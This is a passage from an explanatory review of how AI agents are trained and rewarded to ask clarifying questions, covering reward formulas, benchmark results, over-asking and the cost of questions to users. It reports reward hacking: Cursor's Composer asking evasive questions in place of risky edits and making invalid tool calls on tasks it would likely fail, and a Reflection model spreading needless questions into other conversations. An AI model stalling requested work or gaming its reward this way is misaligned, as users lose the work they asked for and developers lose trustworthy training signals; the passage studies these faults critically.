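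The reward for spotting the gap halves with each turn the model takes before spotting it. If the basic rewards for spotting a gap and for a correct answer are both 1, the model earns 0.3 for spotting it on the first turn or 0.15 on the second, plus 0.7 for solving the completed problem. On a problem with no gap, a correct answer earns 1 and a needless request loses 2.

Suppose the model isn't sure whether a problem is complete. If it answers an incomplete problem, it gets feedback that the answer was wrong, so it can request the information on the next turn and lose only 0.15. A needless request on a complete problem loses 2. Requesting information first is therefore the better choice only if the model is at least 93 per cent sure that something is missing. If the model would never recover from a wrong first answer, and solves 70 per cent of problems once it has the missing number, that threshold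 falls to about 72 per cent. This strict rule suits maths problems, where a missing number is often obvious. A coding agent rarely gets such prompt feedback about a wrong assumption.

The models did learn to tell incomplete problems from complete ones. On an equal mix of the two, Qwen2.5-1.5B recognised 86 per cent of the incomplete problems after training, up from 42 per cent. Its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 3.5 per cent of the complete ones, up from about 2 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter version recognised 89 per cent of the incomplete problems, up from 76, and its false alarms fell from about 2.5 to 1.7 per cent. HiL-Bench has no equivalent false-alarm rates.

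Qiu and colleagues report large gains in the share of incomplete problems that models went on to solve, though much of the gain on larger models came from the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B solved 20.6 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 54.9 per cent when the prompt warned that information might be missing. It solved 62.7 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and 73.5 per cent with GRIL. Accuracy on complete problems rose from 77.1 to 83.7 per cent on one standard set, so learning to request information didn't make the model worse at ordinary maths. Some of that improvement presumably came from the model practising complete problems during training.

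### Scoring the question itself

Some developers score an agent's questions without a list of the missing information. In SpeakRL, Acikgoz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning and then a clarifying question, each between special markers. The model received up to 1 point for the format, and more if a second model judged the question relevant, clear and specific. It received no reward for completing the customer's booking. In booking tests with a simulated customer, the trained model succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time, up from 25.6 per cent, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 44.1 per cent of the time.

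Another version of the same model was trained on pairs of dialogues, one that succeeded through clarification and one that failed without it. This version succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time, with a margin of 3.2 points, so the judged reward added little or nothing beyond training on the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training dialogues, played the customer and, by default, graded the questions, so the trained model may have learned partly to ask questions that Claude Sonnet 4 in particular responds well to.

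SpeakRL's reward always favours asking. A reply without a question loses marks for format and gets none for quality, and Acikgoz and colleagues kept only dialogues that succeeded through clarification. Early in training, the model wrote that it had all the information it needed. By the end, it wrote that it should confirm the customer's plans to avoid mix-ups. Acikgoz and colleagues interpret this as more careful reasoning, but a model that always got a higher reward for asking would also learn to produce reasons for asking. They acknowledge that the reward doesn't discourage unnecessary questions and that this could lead to too many in other settings.

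Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to work out which questions are useful before rewarding any. Their paper, *Asking What Matters*, trains a separate 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions about a bug report. A simulated user answers them, and an unchanged coding agent then uses the answers to try to fix the bug. Rewarding CLARITI when the agent succeeded would have required a full run of the agent for every set of questions, which they considered too expensive.

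They first measured which kinds of information helped the coding agent. GPT-5 rewrote bug reports to omit some kinds, and the agent's success rate across 700 of these reports fell from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. A statistical method that divides credit among factors ranked error information, such as an error message or a trace of where the program crashed, as the most helpful, followed by details of how to make the fix. This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

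The paper also contradicts itself about how often reports leave out each kind of information. In one table, 65 per cent of badly incomplete reports lack error information and 33 per cent lack the expected behaviour, but the text swaps the two figures. This matters because Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information missing most often isn't the information that helps most. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most helpful.

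CLARITI's reward averages four scores: the share of its questions whose answers aren't already in the report, the share that aren't generic or repetitive, the share that the user can answer, and the average importance of what they ask about. Scoring happens in stages, and a set of questions that falls below a threshold at one stage gets zero for the later ones. The table gives results on 250 incomplete reports.

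| Who wrote the questions | Bugs fixed (%) | Questions per report | User could answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 |
| CLARITI, supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2 | 1.5 | 38.2 |
| CLARITI, answerability not rewarded | 24.4 | 2.5 | 34.1 |
| CLARITI, importance not rewarded | 32.0 | 2.2 | 39.0 |
| CLARITI, full reward | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
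| Nobody, complete report | 41.6 | 0 | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the main result is that it did about as well with 41 per cent fewer questions. About 26 per cent of its questions sought error information, compared with 10 per cent of GPT-5's. Answerability seems to matter a great deal, since removing it from the reward eliminated nearly all the benefit. But the share of questions that the user could answer fell only from 37.3 to 34.1 per cent, which is a small change to explain a 12-point drop. Differences between training runs may account for part of the drop.

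In one case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable and GPT-5 Nano's were all redundant. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that this restraint was a by-product of penalising bad questions. The reward also gives no credit for covering every gap, and a second good question about something less important reduces the total by lowering the average importance. Training still doubled the number of questions from 1.5 to 3.0. CLARITI also has to ask everything before the coding agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 missed most of the gaps in HiL-Bench's SQL tasks under the same restriction, and CLARITI struggled with gaps that only someone who understood the code would notice.

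A reward can also come from the model's own probabilities, with no judge. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small question-writer that watches a customer-service agent and can interrupt after any tool call. During training, the developer has a written description *G* of what the customer really wants, *L* tokens long. If *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the reply, the reward is

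$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

The model computes the probability it assigns to the true goal before and after the exchange. If the average log-probability per token rises from −1.5 to −1.2, the reward is 0.3, meaning that each token of the goal is about 35 per cent more probable on average. If the model doesn't ask, the reward is 0. Deng and colleagues also made the simulated customer strict, so that it revealed information only in response to specific, relevant questions. With a more helpful customer, a vague question would reveal the goal and earn the same reward as a good one.

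This reward has no penalty for taking up the customer's time, so even a tiny gain in information justifies a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' objection to reducing uncertainty for its own sake also applies here.

In tests on τ-bench, the trained question-writer asked 1.3 questions per task, while the untrained one asked 4.2. Average success across retail and airline tasks was 17.8 per cent with the trained question-writer and 15.4 per cent with none, a gain of only about two tasks in each domain. Deng and colleagues also report an average gain of 3.7 per cent across five different agent models.

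One of their comparisons gives an idea of how noisy the results are. When they removed the "before" term and rewarded only the probability of the goal after the exchange, success fell to 12.8 per cent. By their own formulas, this change should make no difference, because training compares several candidate questions in the same conversation. The "before" term is the same for all of them and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Unless the implementation treats silence differently in the two versions, the five-point gap comes from chance, and it is larger than the gain from the method itself.

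### Whether the skill transfers

Trinh and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B, trained only on SQL tasks, also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than within a domain. They conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty that it can't resolve by itself. If so, developers may not need to reward questions separately for every kind of work.

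The improvement in both domains could have a less favourable explanation. The SQL and software tasks share the same asking tool, the same Llama model for deciding which questions count, and a similar number of gaps per task. A model could therefore improve in both by learning to phrase questions so that Llama accepts them and to ask several in every task, without getting better at recognising when it needs help. Higher precision is consistent with either explanation.

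Qiu and colleagues tested the maths-trained models on common-sense questions and on questions that require combining facts from several documents, again with necessary information removed. The trained models recognised more of the incomplete questions and answered more of them correctly once they had the missing information. On the common-sense questions, the smallest model's success rate rose by more than 18 points. These test sets were built from incomplete questions, so they don't show whether the trained models also flagged complete questions as incomplete more often outside maths.

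Deng and colleagues trained on retail conversations and tested on airline ones, where customers want different things and the agent has different tools. They also tried replacing the information-gain reward with a language model's judgements of question quality, much as in SpeakRL. Success on retail tasks was 18.3 per cent with either reward. On airline tasks it was 8.0 per cent with the language-model judge, 14.3 per cent without a question-writer and 17.3 per cent with the information-gain reward. This hints that training on a model's judgements of question quality transfers poorly, but with 50 airline tasks the three figures correspond to roughly four, seven and nine successes.

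A better test would use tasks in the new domain that have no missing information. For example, a model trained on HiL-Bench's software tasks could work on BIRD's original database questions, with the asking tool still available. It would ask almost nothing if it had learned to recognise when information is missing, but about four questions per task if it had only learned to ask that many.

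## Too many questions: gaming, user effort and penalties for asking

An agent that asks four questions on every task, whether or not anything is missing, wastes its user's time, and most of the tests described so far would not detect this. Two developers have reported models that learned during training to ask needless or evasive questions.

### Questions in place of risky edits

Cursor trains its Composer model partly on the reactions of people using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains that developers can copy a coding environment closely, but the person overseeing the agent is much harder to copy, and a simulated user always introduces some error. Cursor therefore releases a version of the model in its product, turns people's reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks for regressions and releases the result. The cycle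 takes about five hours.

Part of the reward came from Composer's edits. At one point, Composer started to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The reward could penalise bad code but not the absence of code, so questions scored better than edits on tasks where an edit would probably go badly. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer recognised this, but training on that reward would have the same effect even if it hadn't.

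Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward, but an earlier one shows how this can happen. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward for Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion is worth

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

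so Tab should show nothing when *p* is below 25 per cent. Cursor intended this. The model it trained made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, which works out at about the same number of accepted suggestions. A programmer is happy for autocomplete to stay quiet when it is unsure, but someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug still wants the bug fixed.

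A question earns 0 here, and a wrong guess in a sandbox usually does too. But if a bad edit earns less than 0, asking a question has a higher expected reward than making any edit that is likely enough to fail.

Under Tab's rule, this would have a limit, because an edit with more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance still scores higher than a question. Jackson and colleagues blame a "particular quirk" in Composer's reward, which meant that the incentive never reversed, but they don't describe the quirk. A reward that averaged over the edits the model makes would behave this way. Suppose a task needs three edits, with chances of 90, 70 and 40 per cent of surviving in the codebase. Making all three gives an average of about 67 per cent. Asking a question in place of the riskiest edit raises the average to 80 per cent, and doing the same with the next riskiest raises it to 90.

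Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues say editing would otherwise have fallen steeply. They don't explain the new reward, but they do explain the fix for a similar fault. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then started counting those calls as failures.

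Cursor wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous, so counting every question as a failure would be a mistake. A better rule would give a question credit for what follows it. Under Tab's reward values, an edit with a 10 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15. If an answer raises that chance to 80 per cent, asking and then editing has an expected reward of 0.55, minus the penalty for asking. A question that never leads to an edit would receive only the penalty.

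This is Cursor's own account, and outsiders can't check it. It gives no figures for how often Composer asked or edited before and after the fix. Some of the risky edits may have needed an answer from the user, so it is unclear how many of the questions were evasive, or whether useful questions became rarer after Cursor changed the reward.

### A habit that spread to other conversations

Reflection, which develops open-weight models, had a similar problem with simulated users. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about 500 billion parameters. Reflection trained two "teacher" models, one for coding and other agentic work and one for conversation, safety and following instructions, then trained a single model to imitate both.

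The second teacher's training included tool-use tasks in settings such as customer service. In 59 per cent of these tasks, the agent talked to a simulated user, for about 13 turns and 30 tool calls on average. The user didn't always give all the information at the start, and some tasks explicitly required the agent to ask for the rest. An episode earned a reward of 1 if it met every scoring criterion and 0 otherwise.

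After this training, Reflection noticed the agent asking unnecessary questions in other kinds of conversation, so the habit of asking had spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it. The carry-over claim is that a habit of not asking also spreads, and that agents trained in silent environments will keep quiet with real users. Beam makes this more plausible but provides no direct evidence of it.

Reflection responded by adding two graders to the reward for helpfulness in open-ended chat. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions. The other penalised withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. Reflection checked each kind of flag against human labels and weighted it by how often it was right. It then multiplied the original reward by each grader's factor. As a hypothetical example, if a response would have earned 0.75 but a needless question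 brings a factor of 0.6, it earns 0.45. A plainer response that earns 0.5 without a question would then score higher.

According to Reflection, the penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications. Its account of the fix doesn't include the rates before and after, or whether useful questions fell as well. Useful questions could easily have become rarer in chat, because Reflection cut each chat prompt to the user's first message and scored a single reply, so nobody answered the agent's questions. A sensible clarifying question about an ambiguous message might have drawn a penalty with no chance to lead to a better answer. The tool-use tasks still rewarded questions, so the agent had less reason to stop asking there.

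Reflection's analysis of its other training runs suggests why chat training might not have removed the habit by itself. Reflection predicts how a behaviour will change with nearly the same formula as the earlier one for the tendency to ask. In this formula, *g* is the gap in average reward between the behaviour and its alternatives, measured in standard deviations. If *g* is close to zero, the behaviour stays at whatever level earlier training left it. A judge that barely penalised an extra question at the end of an answer would therefore have left the new habit in place, whereas the graders would have made *g* negative, reducing the habit.

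Reflection measured *g* from a few dozen groups of attempts before training and used it to predict whether faults such as unnecessary formatting would grow or shrink. It doesn't report a prediction for questions, but a developer could make one the same way before paying for the full run.

The merged model may also ask more questions in some kinds of work than in others. On coding tasks it imitated only the agentic teacher, whose reinforcement learning had not included the simulated-user tasks. Reflection also found that the merged model sometimes needed strong cues in the prompt before it behaved like the conversational teacher. Reflection didn't test how the model asks questions, but a model like this could ask too many in chat and too few in a code repository.

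### Telling a model what a question costs

A developer might respond to over-asking by penalizing each question (the *c* in the basic inequality) and raising the penalty until the agent asks about as often as it should. When the penalty appears in the prompt, this works only if the model responds sensibly to it.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models and 2,291 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt offered four answers and the option of consulting an expert, and stated the expert's accuracy, a fixed fee and a penalty for waiting. A correct answer from either the model or the expert earned 1 point, and the fee and penalty applied even if the expert was wrong.

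The researchers measured each model's confidence separately, in a prompt that didn't mention the expert. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the total penalty for asking is 0.1, the model should ask, because asking earns 0.7 on average and answering alone earns 0.6. If the penalty is 1.5, asking is always a mistake, because even a correct expert answer earns −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model earns 0.

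| Stated terms | What the scoring rule implies | What the seven models did |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | Asking falls by 10.1 to 15.6 points | Between a fall of 0.6 and a rise of 14.4 points |
| Expert accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with no costs | Asking rises by 42.0 to 72.4 points | Between a fall of 4.3 and a rise of 5.6 points |
| Waiting cost is 1.5 | Asking on 0% of questions | Asking on 20.8% to 94.1% |

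Models asked more when they were less confident, so they had some sense of when they needed help, but they didn't weigh that need against the penalty for asking. When You and colleagues gave them the accuracies and the penalty, they picked the better action only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of the time, even though they could say which of two numbers was larger at least 98.5 per cent of the time. Stating the expected score of each action raised the rate of better choices to at least 83.4 per cent. But on real questions, adding those scores to the prompt made the models' own answers less accurate.

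These models asked far more readily than the coding agents discussed earlier, probably because the prompt listed help as one of five numbered options. You and colleagues also turned reasoning off and read the decision from the first token, and a model that can think first might do better. A smaller test used several response formats and covered 46 models, including some available only through a company's interface. At the highest waiting cost, 16 of them asked on more than half the questions, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

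You et al. fine-tuned three models while varying expert accuracy and cost, and the average loss from choosing the worse action fell by 59 to 87 per cent on new questions. But the models became less consistent, more often making different choices in situations where consulting had the same expected score.

In a control experiment, You et al. trained one model with the waiting cost fixed at 0.20. It did better than before at high waiting costs, where it should seldom ask, but worse when the charges applied to answering alone instead of to asking. Its choices hardly changed as the expected score for consulting rose and fell. It seems to have learned to ask less in general. A flat charge for questions during reinforcement learning could easily have the same result, and the developer would then have to retrain the model whenever the right amount of asking changed. Varying the charge during training,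 and stating it in the prompt, would at least reward the model for adjusting to it.

### What a question costs a person

Even a model that responds perfectly to a penalty for asking needs that penalty to be the right size. Ask-F1 lowers an agent's score for irrelevant questions, but it counts a relevant question the same whether the user is free or has six other agents waiting. Wang and colleagues work out how much to penalize a question when several agents share one person. They set separate penalties for each period that a task is unfinished, each search, interrupting the person, and the time the person spends answering.

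One of their two coding agents is building the sales report. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer can combine two discounts. Both have sent their questions and finished all their other work. Each period of delay counts as a loss of 1 for the report and 4 for the checkout. The person is available in half of all periods and can answer one question at a time, so if only one question is waiting, it waits two periods on average.

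If each agent had its own person, the delays would cost 2 + 8 = 10. With one person, the best order is to answer the checkout question first. The report then waits four periods on average, and the delays cost 4 + 8 = 12. Wang and colleagues call the extra 2 the pairwise price of shared attention. For two tasks like these, with no work left and no prospect of finding the answer any other way, it is

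$$\frac{\min(w_1, w_2)}{a}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the delay costs and *a* is the chance that the person is available.

Whether other questions are waiting for the person can change whether an agent should look for the answer itself. Suppose the report agent could still search old records, with a 25 per cent chance of success and a penalty of 1 for searching. Answering its question would also take 1 unit of the person's time. If no other question is waiting, a successful search saves 1 for the answer and 2 for the delay, so the expected saving is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than the penalty. If the checkout question is also waiting, a successful search saves another 2, so the expected saving rises to 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 and the agent should search. The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, so a reward that scores each agent separately, with a fixed penalty per question, can't teach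 it to search only in the second.

Sharing matters more as the number of agents grows. Wang and colleagues compared a policy that accounts for competition between agents with one that ignores it. In simulations, the first policy saved only 1.1 per cent on average with three or four tasks, but 12.1 per cent with 48. They also ran a small test in which real language-model agents did purchasing tasks and a script played the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, agents asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks under the first policy and 4.0 under the other. The first policy saved 11.2 per cent on average, but the saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks.

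Asking fewer questions isn't always better, though. In one of their examples, an agent with nothing left to do should search first and ask only if that fails. An agent with one more piece of work should ask at once, because it can work while it waits. This raises the person's chance of having to answer from 50 to 75 per cent, but it is still a good use of their time. Developers who judge agents by how many questions they ask would wrongly mark the second agent down.

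The model leaves out guessing. Wang and colleagues also assume that the system knows how often the person is available and how likely a search is to succeed. Someone has to choose the penalty for an interruption, and Wang and colleagues don't measure how much interruptions burden real users.

Besides interrupting users, clarifying questions may make them less likely to catch errors. *Is That Clear?*, a 2026 study with 180 participants, compared people who had answered clarifying questions with people who hadn't. Both groups read responses containing errors. Those who had answered questions agreed with the erroneous passage 66 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the others, and reported the error 30 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent. With 180 erroneous responses in each condition, differences of this size could still be chance. But if the effect is real, answering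 questions makes people check the result less carefully, perhaps because they assume that the model has understood them. An agent that asks needless questions would then make its user less likely to notice its mistakes.

### Deciding outside the agent

Since models handle these trade-offs badly, a developer can let separate software decide when to get help. A study by You and colleagues tested this with eight models that could answer trivia questions or consult a larger model. A rule compared the model's estimated chance of being right with the larger model's accuracy, after allowing for the penalty for consulting, and chose which answer to use. It scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models did when they chose for themselves. Some of that gain came from avoiding consultations that were certain to lose points. The rule did just as well when it used one overall accuracy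 figure for each model instead of the model's confidence on each question, so most of the benefit came from doing the comparison correctly.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, avoid setting a price at all. The developer instead chooses how often the agent may miss useful help. "Support" in their framework can be a person's answer or a tool such as a database. They minimise how often the agent gets support, subject to

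$$P(\text{agent acts alone} \mid \text{support would have helped}) \le \varepsilon$$

If support would improve the result on 100 of 1,000 tasks and ε is 10 per cent, the agent may go without it on at most ten of those 100. The other 900 tasks don't count towards the error, so the best policy gets support on as few of them as possible. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this policy asks for support when the chance that it would improve the agent's draft is above a threshold. The software estimates that chance.

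The software can find out whether support would help only by asking for it. The algorithm therefore asks occasionally even when it estimates that support is unlikely to help, and uses what it learns to adjust that estimate and its threshold for asking. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and database questions, the algorithm asked for support far less often than the model did when deciding for itself, and it missed useful support about as often or less often.

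This works best when the agent can prepare something and wait before acting on it. For example, an agent could draft a command that deletes customer records, and the software could decide whether to show it to the user before running it. It doesn't help the agent work out what to ask when a sensible question depends on details found twenty steps into a repair. Kiyani and colleagues also treat every request for support as equally burdensome, so a developer whose users run many agents at once would still need something like Wang and colleagues' prices to decide whose question goes first.
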